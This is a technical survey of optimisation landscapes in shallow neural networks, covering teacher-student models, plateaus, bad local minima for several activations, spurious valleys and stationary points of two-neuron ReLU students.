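With three or more neurons, the terms of degree one and two do not determine the individual neurons. For example, rotating three orthonormal teacher vectors together about the direction of their sum moves each vector but leaves the sum and the matrix A unchanged. Only terms of degree three or more change under this rotation. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, the array of third powers alone determines them up to order.

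These terms also invalidate the convexity argument. The loss is convex in the arrays, as it was in A, but the sums of m third or fourth powers generally do not form a convex set, unlike the matrices that a quadratic student can produce when m ≥ d.

*Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) estimates how much the higher terms delay training when width and input dimension grow in proportion and each example is used once. The student first learns the linear and quadratic terms. Its neurons begin to align with individual teacher neurons after on the order of m^r/(log m)^(r−2) examples, where r is the lowest degree above two among the activation's terms. This is m³/log m for erf and tanh, and m⁴/(log m)² for softplus and ReLU.

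### A different loss without bad minima

Ge and colleagues first trained ReLU students of the teacher's width with the ordinary loss, using fresh Gaussian examples at every step. The error did not reach zero under any learning-rate schedule they tried. Training can fail this way even when the teacher's vectors are orthogonal and the student has the correct output weights.

Ge and colleagues' first remedy keeps only the parts of degree two and four in the student's activation and leaves the labels unchanged. The loss then consists of the matrix term, the fourth-order term and a constant. Stochastic gradient descent on this loss recovered randomly generated teachers, and they conjecture that the loss has no bad minima under mild assumptions.

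For a second loss they do have one. Let v_r be the teacher's vectors, orthonormal and d in number, with positive output weights a_r. Up to constant factors, the loss is

G(W) = Σ_r a_r Σ_{j≠k} (v_r·w_j)²(v_r·w_k)² − μ Σ_r a_r Σ_j (v_r·w_j)⁴ + λ Σ_j (|w_j|² − 1)².

The first term is large when two student neurons overlap with the same teacher neuron. The second, with a small coefficient μ, lowers the loss when a student neuron aligns with a single teacher neuron. The third keeps the student neurons' lengths near one.

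G contains the unknown vectors v_r, but training does not require them. The average of y·h₄(w·x) over Gaussian inputs is c₄ Σ_r a_r(v_r·w)⁴, so multiplying each label by a suitable fourth-degree polynomial of the student's weights and the input gives an unbiased estimate of each of the first two terms.

When every student vector but one is fixed and the remaining vector w must have length one, the first term is a quadratic function of w, with one coefficient for each teacher neuron that measures how strongly the other students already overlap with it. This helps because a quadratic function on a sphere has no bad local minima, and this one is smallest when w points to the teacher neuron with the lowest coefficient. The second term is necessary because the output weights may differ. When the largest is more than twice the smallest, Ge and colleagues found bad local minima of the first term,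 typically with a student vector that mixes a few teacher vectors.

Ge and colleagues prove that when μ is small enough and λ is large enough, every local minimum of G is global and every saddle is strict. At each minimum, the student's neurons match the teacher's up to order, sign and a small change in length. Linear regression then finds the output weights, after which the signs can be determined. Stochastic gradient descent comes within ε of a minimum in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. An estimate of G from polynomially many samples has nearly the same landscape. They also extend the result to teachers with fewer than d neurons and to teachers whose weight vectors are linearly independent but not orthogonal.

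The assumptions are restrictive. The inputs must be Gaussian, the teacher's output weights must all be positive, and c₄ must not be zero. Softplus and ReLU have nonzero c₄, but c₄ is zero for erf, tanh and the sigmoid, so G reduces to its length penalty and contains no information about the teacher.

### The plateau of erf students

For erf, the ordinary loss can be calculated in closed form. With σ(z) = erf(z/√2), the Gaussian average is

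E[σ(u·x)σ(v·x)] = (2/π) arcsin(u·v / √((1 + |u|²)(1 + |v|²))).

For unit vectors this is (2/π) arcsin(u·v/2), and its power series gives the squared coefficients c₁² = 1/π ≈ 0.318 and c₃² = 1/(24π) ≈ 0.013. The squared coefficients of all degrees add up to 1/3, so the linear term accounts for about 95% of a neuron's output variance and the cubic term for 4%. A student can therefore remove most of the error by matching the sum of the teacher's vectors, without telling the teacher's neurons apart.

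Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, analysed this kind of training in 1995 for networks with output weights of one. In their model, a matched student with an orthonormal teacher first approaches a stationary point where all m student vectors are identical. Each points along the sum of the teacher's vectors and has squared length 1/(2m − 1). The squared error there, which is 2L, equals

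m/3 − m²(2/π) arcsin(1/(2m)).

For m = 2 the error is 0.023, compared with 0.667 for a student that always outputs zero. For wide networks the error approaches 1/3 − 1/π ≈ 0.015 per teacher neuron. This is the combined contribution of all degrees above one, so in this limit the student has learned only the linear part of the teacher.

Is the symmetric point a saddle or a bad minimum? Let the neurons move apart by small amounts δ_j that add up to zero. The part of the Hessian that never has negative eigenvalues cancels, and the loss changes by ½ Σ_j δ_jᵀMδ_j, where M = E[(f(x) − y)σ″(w·x)xxᵀ] and w is the common student vector. Take a direction u of length one that lies in the span of the teacher's vectors and is perpendicular to their sum, such as (v₁ − v₂)/√2. Integrating by parts under the Gaussian gives

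uᵀMu = −E[σ″(v₁·x)σ″(w·x)] = −(2/π) m / (√(2m − 1)(2m + 1)^(3/2)).

This is negative for every m ≥ 2, so the symmetric point is a strict saddle. For m = 2, moving the two neurons a distance s in opposite directions, one towards v₁ and the other towards v₂, lowers the loss by about 0.066s². The curvature is zero when the neurons separate along a direction that doesn't affect the teacher's output.

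This small negative curvature produces the plateau. Under gradient flow, the differences between student neurons grow by a factor of e every 15 time units for m = 2 and every 66 for m = 10. If the student's neurons start out nearly identical relative to the teacher's directions, several such periods pass before the loss visibly falls and specialisation ends the plateau. *On-line learning dynamics of ReLU neural networks using statistical physics techniques* (2019) finds the same pattern for two ReLU neurons, whose plateau has a single unstable direction.

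*Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) studies erf students wider than the teacher, with outputs scaled so that they do not grow with width. The height of the plateau does not depend on the student's width, but its length is proportional to the width. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the width keeps the length the same at every width.

A finite sample may add another obstacle. *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026) compares activations using equilibrium statistical physics, which describes typical trained networks rather than the path of gradient descent. As the sample grows, ReLU students specialise gradually, while sigmoidal students specialise abruptly, and their unspecialised state can persist after the specialised one becomes better.

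### Students narrower than the teacher

The symmetric point also gives the lowest loss a single neuron can reach. Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023), in *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, study students with trainable output weights and teachers with m* neurons, orthonormal vectors and output weights of one. They prove that a single erf, tanh, sigmoid or softplus neuron at a stationary point with non-zero weights points in the direction of the sum of the teacher's vectors or opposite to it. For erf, the optimal neuron has squared length 1/(2m* − 1) and output weight m*, so it computes the same function as m* merged neurons.

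Single-neuron solutions can be combined in wider erf students. Because erf is odd, two neurons with perpendicular weight vectors have uncorrelated outputs. If some or all of the teacher's neurons are divided into m separate groups and each student neuron has the optimal weights for a different group, the student neurons do not affect one another. Şimşek and colleagues prove that this configuration is a stationary point. They call it a copy-average point because a student neuron copies the teacher neuron if its group has one member and averages the members if its group is larger.

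The squared error of a copy-average point is the sum of the errors of its groups, plus 1/3 for each teacher neuron that no student covers. With two students and four teacher neurons, the possibilities are:

| Group sizes | Uncovered teacher neurons | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.041 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 0.046 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.357 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.667 |

Each teacher neuron added to a group that one student neuron averages adds less error than the one before, so one large group gives less error than two medium ones. Şimşek and colleagues prove in general that, in the best copy-average point, m − 1 student neurons each copy one teacher neuron and the last student neuron averages all the rest.

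They then ran gradient flow on the exact population loss from 20 random starts for each pair of widths. With students of 8, 12 and 16 neurons, every run ended at the best copy-average point when the ratio m/m* was below about 0.46. When it was above about 0.6, every run ended near a configuration in which each student neuron approximately copies a different teacher neuron and none averages the remaining teacher neurons. Both outcomes occurred between these ratios.

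The approximate copies have a lower loss than the best copy-average point only when m/m* exceeds about 0.75. At a ratio of two thirds, for example, every run ended at a higher loss than a known configuration. These end points are therefore not global minima, and since gradient flow settles there from random starts, they are very probably bad local minima. Under Gaussian inputs, a quadratic student with positive output weights has no bad local minima at any width.

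When the teacher has one, two or three more neurons than the student, the best copy-average point changes from a minimum to a strict saddle as both networks widen, because its lowest curvature becomes negative. Şimşek and colleagues conjecture that this point is the global minimum when the student is sufficiently narrow relative to the teacher. ReLU students ended at similar configurations, but the neurons do not decouple exactly because ReLU is not odd.

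### Close to the teacher

At matched width, the teacher's own weights are a global minimum, and smooth activations give it a better shape than z² does. Move each weight vector w*_j by a small amount b_j. The curvature of the loss in this direction is

E[(σ′(w*₁·x)(b₁·x) + … + σ′(w*_m·x)(b_m·x))²],

which is zero only if the sum in brackets is zero for almost every input. For z², the choice b₁ = w*₂ and b₂ = −w*₁ makes it zero, because the two products cancel. This is a small rotation of the weights that leaves A unchanged.

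*Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2017) proves that no such flat direction exists for erf, tanh and the sigmoid if the teacher's vectors are linearly independent. The proof requires σ′ to be nonnegative and to satisfy three inequalities that rule out linear and quadratic functions. Softplus also meets these conditions, although it is not among the paper's examples. Its derivative is ½ plus a bounded odd function, so the inequalities follow from Cauchy-Schwarz and the bound.

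The theorem also covers the empirical loss. With Gaussian inputs and known output weights, this loss has positive curvature in every direction near the teacher once the sample size n exceeds d times a polynomial in m, log d and measures of how close the teacher's vectors are to linear dependence. One of these measures can grow exponentially with m. Gradient descent that starts in this region and draws fresh samples at every step reduces the squared distance to the teacher by a constant factor per step.

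Zhong and colleagues bring the student into this region by estimating a third-order tensor from the labels and decomposing it into the teacher's directions. Their guarantee for this step covers only homogeneous activations, such as ReLU and its square. For erf, tanh, the sigmoid and softplus, their guarantee applies only if the student starts inside the region.

### Bad minima at matched width

Softplus networks can have bad local minima even though softplus is smooth. The function log(1 + e^(βz))/β is always within (log 2)/β of ReLU, so as β grows, the population loss of a softplus network approaches that of the ReLU network uniformly on any bounded set of weights.

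Suppose the ReLU loss has a bad local minimum with positive curvature in every direction. On a small sphere around it, the ReLU loss is higher than at the centre by at least some fixed margin. Once β is large enough, the softplus loss is also higher everywhere on the sphere than at the centre, so it has a local minimum inside the sphere. The loss there is still positive, so the minimum is bad.

ReLU students with as many neurons as the teacher have bad local minima when there are six neurons and the teacher's vectors are orthonormal. The steep softplus is ordinary softplus with its input multiplied by β and its output divided by β. Ordinary softplus students of matched width therefore have bad local minima when the teacher's vectors are orthogonal and long enough. The argument gives no usable bound on the length and does not cover teacher vectors of length one.

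It does not extend to erf and tanh, which approach a step function rather than ReLU as their weights grow. For a matched erf or tanh student with two or more neurons, the results above show that the teacher is a well-shaped minimum. For erf with an orthonormal teacher, they also show that the symmetric point is a strict saddle. They do not settle whether a bad local minimum exists elsewhere. With one neuron, the sign argument for increasing activations rules out all bad local minima.

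### Experiments with small networks

*Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* reports experiments on tanh, softplus and ReLU students of matched width. All weights and biases are trained on 10,000 Gaussian inputs, first by gradient flow and then with a second-order optimiser. A run succeeds if the loss falls below 10⁻¹⁸.

The experiments compare three kinds of teacher. "Spread" teachers have weight vectors pointing in directions as different as possible, varied biases, and equal numbers of +1 and −1 output weights. "Random" teachers have normally distributed weight vectors, no biases, and random output weights. "Clustered" teachers have weight vectors within 22.5 degrees of a common direction, evenly spaced biases, and output weights of +1. The table gives the percentage of completed runs that succeeded.

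| Teacher | Activation | d = 2, m = 2 | d = 2, m = 4 | d = 2, m = 8 | d = 8, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | tanh | 99 | 82 | 54 | 98 |
| Spread | softplus | 89 | 80 | 34 | 91 |
| Spread | ReLU | 72 | 65 | 50 | 82 |
| Random | tanh | 99 | 67 | 23 | 98 |
| Random | softplus | 77 | 30 | 9 | 77 |
| Random | ReLU | 67 | 48 | 27 | 79 |
| Clustered | tanh | 95 | 38 | 6 | 94 |
| Clustered | softplus | 54 | 9 | 0 | 34 |
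| Clustered | ReLU | 52 | 31 | 8 | 63 |

Most settings have 1,500 completed runs, but many tanh runs with eight neurons did not finish in time. Only 312 finished for spread teachers, so those percentages are less reliable.

Tanh students rarely fail with two neurons, or with four neurons in eight dimensions. They often fail when several neurons share a two-dimensional input, where the teacher's vectors cannot be linearly independent and the theorem of Zhong and colleagues does not apply. Softplus is not reliably easier than ReLU, and it does considerably worse with clustered teachers and four neurons.

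A failed run does not prove that a bad minimum exists. The analysis includes every saved run, converged or not, and a nearly flat region can stop a student as effectively as a minimum. A minimum of the loss on 10,000 inputs may also not be a minimum of the population loss.

For ReLU, the paper separates the failures into two types. In the first, the boundary where a neuron switches on has moved outside the data, so the neuron is either inactive or linear on every training input. In the second, all boundaries lie within the data and the student is still stuck. Students of spread teachers have fewer failures of the first type and more of the second. Teachers whose output weights share a sign tend to produce the first type, while those with mixed signs tend to produce the second. Spreading the directions alone or mixing the signs alone raised the success rate only slightly above that of the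 clustered teachers, so the high success rate of spread teachers needs both.

The overlap between the student's initial neurons and the teacher's, under the best one-to-one matching, predicts success and failures of the first type better than chance, but it does not predict failures of the second type. Training the output weights faster and the hidden biases more slowly raised the success rate, mainly because fewer neurons left the data. Training the biases faster lowered the success rate. Replacing gradient flow with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each weight, did not help.

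## Arbitrary data instead of a teacher

Without a teacher, a positive loss no longer shows that a stationary point is spurious, so a proof that it is bad has to produce better weights. The theorem for quadratic students with m ≥ d holds on any data, so that activation does not need a teacher. Research on other activations usually trains every weight, including the output weights a_j, a bias b_j for each neuron and often an output bias c:

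f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_mσ(w_m·x + b_m) + c,

with loss ½ Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)².

### Linear networks

With the simplest activation, σ(z) = z, a network computes only linear functions, but its loss is still non-convex in the weights. As Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) recount in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that some shallow linear networks have no bad local minima under the squared loss. Kawaguchi extended this to deep linear networks in 2016 and showed that every stationary point other than a global minimum is a saddle.

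The proof is short for a network with one hidden layer, one output and no biases. The network computes r·x with r = a₁w₁ + … + a_mw_m, and the loss is convex in r. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to r. The gradient for w_j is a_jg, and the derivative for a_j is g·w_j. If any a_j is non-zero at a stationary point, g must be zero, so r is optimal. If every a_j is zero and g is not, then changing a₁ by ε and w₁ by −tg changes the loss by −εt|g|² plus a term proportional to ε². This change is negative for t large enough compared with ε, so the point is a strict saddle.

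Deeper linear networks can have saddle points that are not strict. For example, a chain of three weights a, b and c with the loss (1 − abc)² has a saddle point at the origin. All second derivatives of the loss are zero there, although the loss falls when a, b and c increase together.

These results hold for any labels. Yun and colleagues also go beyond the squared loss. They consider any loss whose only stationary points, as a function of the product of the weight matrices, are global minima. If every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output, then every stationary point of the loss as a function of the individual matrices is either a global minimum or a saddle.

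### ReLU students stuck at the best linear fit

A ReLU network can imitate a linear one, and this creates bad minima on almost every data set. Take one-dimensional inputs 0, 1 and 2 with labels 0, 0 and 1. The best straight line is x/2 − 1/6, with loss 1/12. A student with two neurons can reproduce it as

max(x/2 + 5/6, 0) − 1,

with a second neuron that has w = 0, b = 1 and output weight zero. Both neurons are active on all three inputs, and they stay active after any small change to the weights. The student's predictions therefore remain on a straight line, and no line has a lower loss, so this is a local minimum. It is a bad one, because max(x − 1, 0) fits the labels exactly. That function is itself a single ReLU neuron with a bias, so labels from a teacher do not prevent the problem.

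Yun and colleagues prove that the same construction works for any finite data set with distinct inputs and one output, if m ≥ 2 and no linear function with a constant term fits the labels. Large enough biases make every neuron active on every input. To find better weights, they sort the examples by the prediction of the best linear fit. The errors of that fit sum to zero over the whole list, but the list can usually be cut so that the errors on each side do not sum to zero. Two neurons that face in opposite directions, with kinks near the cut, can then raise all predictions on one side and lower those on the other by the same amount. In the example, cutting after the first input and shifting the predictions by 1/9 reduces the loss from 0.083 to 0.065. If a data set has no such cut, they first tilt the linear fit slightly.

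Extra width does not remove the bad minima, since any number of neurons can be active on the whole sample. The same minima occur even when the kink is tiny, as in an activation with slope 1 for negative inputs and 1.001 for positive ones. There are infinitely many of them, because multiplying w_j and b_j by any positive number and dividing a_j by it does not change the network's function.

The construction requires all inputs to lie on one side of every kink. This is possible for a finite sample, but Gaussian inputs are unbounded, so the argument does not apply to the Gaussian population loss.

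### Three data points for sigmoid and tanh

For smooth activations, which have no linear piece where the student can get stuck, Yun and colleagues use a student with two neurons and the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) with labels 0, 0 and 1. The third input is the midpoint of the other two, so the best linear fit predicts 1/3 everywhere and has loss 1/3. To do better, the student must predict more at the midpoint than the average of its predictions at the other two inputs.

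For the sigmoid, the bad minimum has both weight vectors at (−1.10, −1.10), both output weights at 2/3 and all biases at zero. Each neuron outputs ¼ on every input, so the student predicts 1/3. At that output the sigmoid curves upward, so if a neuron's two weights become unequal, its output at the midpoint drops below the average of the ends. Let s₁ and s₂ be the differences between the two weights of each neuron. To leading order, the loss is then at least

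1/3 + (7s₁² + 6s₁s₂ + 7s₂²)/768,

which is never below 1/3. Yet two sigmoid neurons can fit the data perfectly, with weight vectors (0, −1.10) and (−1.10, −1.95) and output weights of about 129 and −257.

Tanh has a bad minimum for a slightly different reason. Both weight vectors are (0.55, 0.55), which makes each neuron output ½, and the output weights are 1 and −1/3. Tanh curves downward at this point, so tilting the first neuron does raise the midpoint relative to the ends, which lowers the loss. But the tilt also drives the two end predictions apart, which raises the loss by more. The second neuron can cancel part of the tilt, but not enough to prevent a net increase. The added loss is (15s₁² − 18s₁s₂ + 7s₂²)/192, which is positive unless s₁ and s₂ are both zero.

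On the same data, a ReLU student without biases has a bad local minimum at weights (¼, ¼) and output weights 2/3. A quadratic student also has one, with both of its output weights equal to 1/6. This does not contradict the quadratic theorem for arbitrary data, which keeps the output weights fixed, while here a perfect fit requires an output weight to become negative.

In each case, a teacher as wide as the student could have produced the labels. The example lacks a rich input distribution because it has only three inputs, all on one line.

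### Bad minima at any width

Yu and Chen's long-accepted 1995 theorem on wide sigmoid networks assumes at least as many neurons as examples. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2019) gives a counterexample to it. The paper's main theorem covers every activation σ that has a point where σ, σ′ and σ″ all exist and are non-zero. This class includes sigmoid, tanh, softplus, ELU and Swish, and its members can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily well. The network may have any depth and width, as long as its last hidden layer has at least two neurons.

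With one hidden layer, the construction starts from a student whose weight vectors are all zero, whose biases all equal b₀ and whose output weights all equal 1/m. It predicts σ(b₀) for every input. Let e_i = σ(b₀) − y_i be its error on example i. Ding and colleagues choose the labels so that

- the errors sum to zero, and so do the products e_ix_i,
- the matrix Σ_i e_ix_ix_iᵀ is diagonal, and its diagonal entries all have the sign of σ″(b₀).

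If the weight vector of neuron j moves from zero to a small vector δ_j, the neuron's output changes by a constant, a term proportional to δ_j·x_i and a term ½σ″(b₀)(δ_j·x_i)². The first two do not change the loss to first order, because the errors are uncorrelated with constants and with the inputs. The third raises the loss, since every output weight is positive. No small change lowers the loss, so the point is a local minimum.

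The matrix in the second condition is, up to a factor n, the matrix G from the proof for quadratic students. There, a positive semidefinite G at a stationary point implied a global minimum. With trainable output weights, it implies only that adding neurons with positive output weights cannot reduce the loss, but adding a neuron with a negative output weight still can.

One example is a softplus student with d = 1, trained on the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with labels 0.593, 0.893 and 0.593. With b₀ = 0, the student predicts log 2 ≈ 0.693 everywhere, its errors are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1, and its loss is 0.03. This is a bad local minimum at every width from two up. Changing one neuron's output weight to −0.05 and raising the others so that the total remains 1 does not change the predictions, because every neuron has the same output. Giving the neuron with the negative output weight a small nonzero input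 weight then lowers the loss.

The theorem requires n > d²/2 + 3d/2, because the errors must satisfy one condition for each constant, linear and quadratic term in the inputs. For d = 10 this means at least 66 examples, and for images with 784 pixels at least 308,505. Almost any inputs work, but the labels have to match the construction, so the set of suitable labels has zero volume in the space of possible labels.

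Ding and colleagues remove the restriction on the labels for sigmoid networks with d = 1 and m ≥ n > 5. They merge all neurons into one and show that the resulting network has a strict local minimum that persists under small changes in the labels. Splitting this neuron back into many gives a bad local minimum in the wide network for a set of labels with positive volume. The question remains open for deeper smooth networks and randomly perturbed labels.

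If the activation has a linear piece, as ReLU does, the labels don't have to be specially chosen. A deep network then has a local minimum with positive loss on almost any data set with n > d + 1, provided every hidden layer is wider than the input. This minimum is bad whenever the network can fit the data.

Very small samples are an exception. With two distinct one-dimensional inputs and at least two hidden neurons, Ding and colleagues prove that there are no bad local minima if σ is analytic, σ(0) ≠ 0 and σ′ is never zero, as for sigmoid and softplus. The construction above fails in this case because two errors that sum to zero and are uncorrelated with the inputs must both be zero. Bad local minima reappear with a third example.

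### Intrinsic dimension and spurious valleys

Widening the network removes spurious valleys as long as the activation can produce only a limited variety of functions on the inputs. Venturi and colleagues measure that variety for networks without biases. Their upper intrinsic dimension is the dimension of the space spanned by the functions σ(w·x) for all w. The lower intrinsic dimension is the smallest width at which a student with trainable output weights can represent every function in that space.

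For z², the space consists of all linear combinations of the products x_ix_k. With d = 10, the upper dimension is 55, while the lower is only 10, since a symmetric 10 by 10 matrix has 10 orthogonal eigenvectors. A polynomial activation of degree p produces only products of up to p input coordinates, and there are finitely many of these, so both dimensions are finite. A non-polynomial activation, such as erf or softplus, has terms of unlimited degree in its Hermite series, so both dimensions are infinite for Gaussian inputs. On a sample of n inputs, however, only a function's n predictions matter, so the upper dimension is at most n for any activation.

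Venturi and colleagues prove that a student at least as wide as the upper intrinsic dimension has no spurious valleys, for any labels and any loss that is convex in the prediction. Their path to a global minimum has two parts:

1. If the functions computed by the neurons do not span the whole space, some neurons are redundant. Shifting their output weights onto other neurons leaves the predictions unchanged, and once their output weights are zero, their weight vectors can move freely until all the functions together span the space.
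2. The output weights alone can now produce the best possible predictions. The loss is convex in them, so it never rises along the straight line to their optimum.

For a finite sample, m ≥ n is therefore enough with any continuous activation. Quadratic students with the squared loss need only m ≥ 2d + 1, which is 21 instead of 55 for d = 10. Linear networks of any depth need no minimum width.

The first part requires every hidden neuron to connect to every output. *On the Landscape of One-hidden-layer Sparse Networks and Beyond* (Lin, Sun and Zhang, 2022) constructs spurious valleys in wide networks that lack some connections in both layers, even when the activation is linear.

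Venturi and colleagues prove that, for non-negative activations, some data distribution creates a spurious valley whenever the student's width m is at most half the activation's lower intrinsic dimension for d − 1 inputs. For softplus, sigmoid and ReLU, this dimension is infinite when d − 1 is at least 2, so such a distribution exists for every width.

For ReLU, the construction uses two kinds of input, each with probability one half. The first kind varies only in the first d − 1 coordinates, and its labels come from m neurons with positive output weights that no m − 1 such neurons can approximate well. The second kind lies on the last axis, and its labels are a large negative multiple of one ReLU neuron. If all the student's output weights are positive, it can fit the first kind perfectly but can do no better than output zero on the second. Using one neuron to fit the negative labels instead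 would lower the overall loss, but that neuron's output weight must first pass through zero, where the student fits neither kind well. Suitable label scales make both this barrier and the eventual drop in loss arbitrarily large.

Such valleys need not matter in practice. Venturi and colleagues prove that when a ReLU student's hidden weights and biases start at random, a path along which the loss never rises leads close to the lowest loss any predictor could reach. The remaining gap shrinks roughly as 1/m. Only the output weights change along this path, and they note that training only those weights usually works less well than training both layers.

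### Flat minima without valleys

For wide networks on a finite sample with m ≥ n, Ding and colleagues find bad local minima and Venturi and colleagues exclude spurious valleys. These results are consistent because a loss can have bad local minima without spurious valleys, as (1 − aw²)² does.

The ReLU student on the inputs 0, 1 and 2 has a bad local minimum with loss 1/12, but a path leads from it to zero loss along which the loss never rises. At the minimum, the second neuron has output weight zero, so its weight and bias can move from (0, 1) to (1, −1) without changing the loss. Then the output weight of the first neuron falls from 1 to 0, that of the second rises from 0 to 1, and the output bias rises from −1 to 0, all at the same rate. After a fraction t of this change, the predictions have moved the same fraction of the way to the labels, and the loss is (1 − t)²/12. Gradient descent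 started at the minimum does not take this path because the gradient there is zero.

Without spurious valleys, no bad local minimum can be strict, meaning lower than all nearby points. Every bad minimum is part of a flat set, and a path along that set eventually reaches a point where the loss can fall. The same is true in the softplus example, where the loss can fall once one output weight becomes negative.

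The theorem that narrow students can have valleys is also consistent with the theorem that wide students have none. In the first, the adversary chooses the distribution after the width is known. In the second, the sample is fixed before the width is chosen, and m = n is enough to rule out valleys. Both theorems concern the loss without weight decay. Adding weight decay changes the stationary points of wide ReLU networks on finite data.

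### A benign landscape can still be hard to train on

Some problems have a loss landscape without bad minima, yet gradient descent cannot solve them in reasonable time. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for tree tensor networks, which generalise deep linear networks by replacing the chain of matrices with a tree. Each node combines vectors from several branches in a way that is linear in each vector separately, so the network can multiply its inputs and compute non-linear functions.

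A tree tensor network can represent any logical formula that uses each input once, including parity, which tells whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd. Kearns proved that no algorithm that uses the data only through averages of limited accuracy can efficiently learn the parity of an unknown subset of the bits. Full-batch gradient descent is such an algorithm, since a gradient is an average over the data. It therefore cannot learn some targets in polynomially many steps, even though the network can represent them exactly.

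Furman and colleagues prove that the population squared loss has no bad local minima among minimum-norm weights, for every target that the network can represent. Minimum-norm weights have the smallest norm of all weights that produce the same function, and gradient flow that starts from them keeps this property. From any other weights with positive loss, there is a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. Furman and colleagues checked the result on minima in the proof assistant Lean, and they give examples of bad local minima that appear when the theorem's conditions are relaxed.

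Furman and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from very flat saddles. All spurious stationary points lie where the network uses less than its full capacity. For the parity of d bits, one such point is where every entry of every tensor is ½. Within a small distance r of this point, the loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(d/2+1). Near a strict saddle, the loss can fall in proportion to r², whereas here the exponent is 33 for 64 bits. They do not prove that training from a typical start comes near this saddle, so the link between its flatness and the hardness of parity remains a conjecture.

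The hardness theorem does not depend on that link. It shows that having only global minima does not by itself guarantee fast training, even when the network can represent the target exactly. Bounding the training time requires a further guarantee, for example that every point with high loss has either a sizeable gradient or sizeable negative curvature. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for quadratic students.

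## Two ReLU neurons learning from two

The smallest ReLU problem in which student neurons have to specialise has two teacher neurons and two student neurons. In 2026, Li and colleagues published the first complete classification of stationary points for a ReLU student learning from more than one teacher neuron. As before, the inputs are Gaussian, all output weights are one, and there are no biases. If the angle α between the teacher's weight vectors is at most 90 degrees, every stationary point where both student weight vectors are nonzero is a global minimum or a strict saddle.

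### The loss in lengths and angles

For two ReLU neurons with weight vectors u and v at an angle θ, the Gaussian average of the product of their outputs is

E[σ(u·x)σ(v·x)] = |u||v| q(θ), with q(θ) = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/(2π).

The function q falls from ½ at 0 degrees to about 0.159 at 90 degrees and to 0 at 180 degrees. Let the teacher's vectors v₁ and v₂ have length one, let γ be the angle between the students, and let θ_ij be the angle between w_i and v_j. Expanding the squared error gives

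L = ¼(|w₁|² + |w₂|²) + |w₁||w₂| q(γ) − Σ_i |w_i| (q(θ_i1) + q(θ_i2)) + ½ + q(α).

The last two terms are the loss of a student with zero weights, which is 0.659 at α = 90 degrees.

Tian (2017), in *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network*, derived the gradient in the same terms. With ŵ₁ for the direction of w₁, it is

2π ∂L/∂w₁ = πw₁ + (π − γ)w₂ − (π − θ₁₁)v₁ − (π − θ₁₂)v₂ + (|w₂| sin γ − sin θ₁₁ − sin θ₁₂) ŵ₁,

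and the gradient for w₂ follows by swapping the students. Tian also used symmetry to describe stationary points where a student lies outside the teacher plane, the plane that contains v₁ and v₂. Rotations that keep this plane fixed do not change the loss, so for d ≥ 4 such points always come in continuous families.

### Partial results before the classification

Li and colleagues credit Tian with the conjecture that this loss has no spurious local minima. The formal conjecture in the 2017 paper is narrower. It states that a certain function of two student directions and one teacher direction, all in one plane, is positive when the teacher direction lies between the student directions and negative when it lies outside them. Tian found no exception on a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 points. If the conjecture holds, two students with different directions in the teacher plane cannot be at a stationary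 point when both lie between the teacher's vectors or both lie outside them. The conjecture does not settle the case where one student lies between the teacher's vectors and the other lies outside them, or any case where a student is not in the plane.

Wu, Luo and Lee (2018), in *No Spurious Local Minima in a Two Hidden Unit ReLU Network*, proved that every local minimum is global when the teacher vectors are orthogonal and the student vectors are held at length one. The length constraint excludes the saddle that dominates ordinary training, where both students have length 0.755.

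### The complete list

Let v̄ be the unit vector along the bisector of the teacher's vectors, and v_Δ the unit vector along their difference v₁ − v₂. Two lengths appear in the classification:

r₊ = (2/π)[(π − α/2) cos(α/2) + sin(α/2)],

r₋ = (2/π)[sin(α/2) − (α/2) cos(α/2)].

They are the best lengths for a single student that points along v̄ or along −v̄. If both students point along v̄, their loss depends only on the sum s of their lengths:

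L = ½ + q(α) − r₊²/4 + (s − r₊)²/4.

This explains why the saddles on the bisector form a segment. Up to the order of the students, the full list for α ≤ 90 degrees is the teacher, three families of saddles on the line through the bisector, and one family outside the teacher plane. The table gives the values at 90 degrees, where r₊ ≈ 1.511 and r₋ ≈ 0.097. The curvature is along one escape direction of length one. In the two rows where only the sum of the lengths is fixed, the curvature is for equal lengths.

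| Students | Loss | Curvature along an escape direction |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ and v₂ | 0 | none (global minimum) |
| both along v̄, lengths adding up to 1.511 | 0.089 | −0.60 |
| 1.511v̄ and −0.097v̄ | 0.086 | −4.16 |
| 0.742v̄ + 0.409ξ and 0.742v̄ − 0.409ξ | 0.074 | −0.24 |
| both along −v̄, lengths adding up to 0.097 | 0.657 | −9.32 |

In the fourth row, ξ is any unit vector perpendicular to the teacher plane, so this family requires d ≥ 3. The two students are mirror images across the plane, and α determines their length and their angle to the bisector (28.9 degrees here). The pair 1.511v̄ and −0.097v̄ has one student between the teacher's vectors and one outside them, which is the case Tian left open.

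Merged students can always improve by separating. On an input perpendicular to their common direction v̄, both output zero, while the teacher outputs sin(α/2)|v_Δ·x|. If two students of length r move apart to rv̄ + δv_Δ and rv̄ − δv_Δ, their total output rises on inputs close to this boundary and stays the same everywhere else. The added output is where the students were too low, and to second order the loss falls by μδ², with

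μ = 2 sin(α/2)/(πr).

The squared error caused by the separation itself is only of order δ³.

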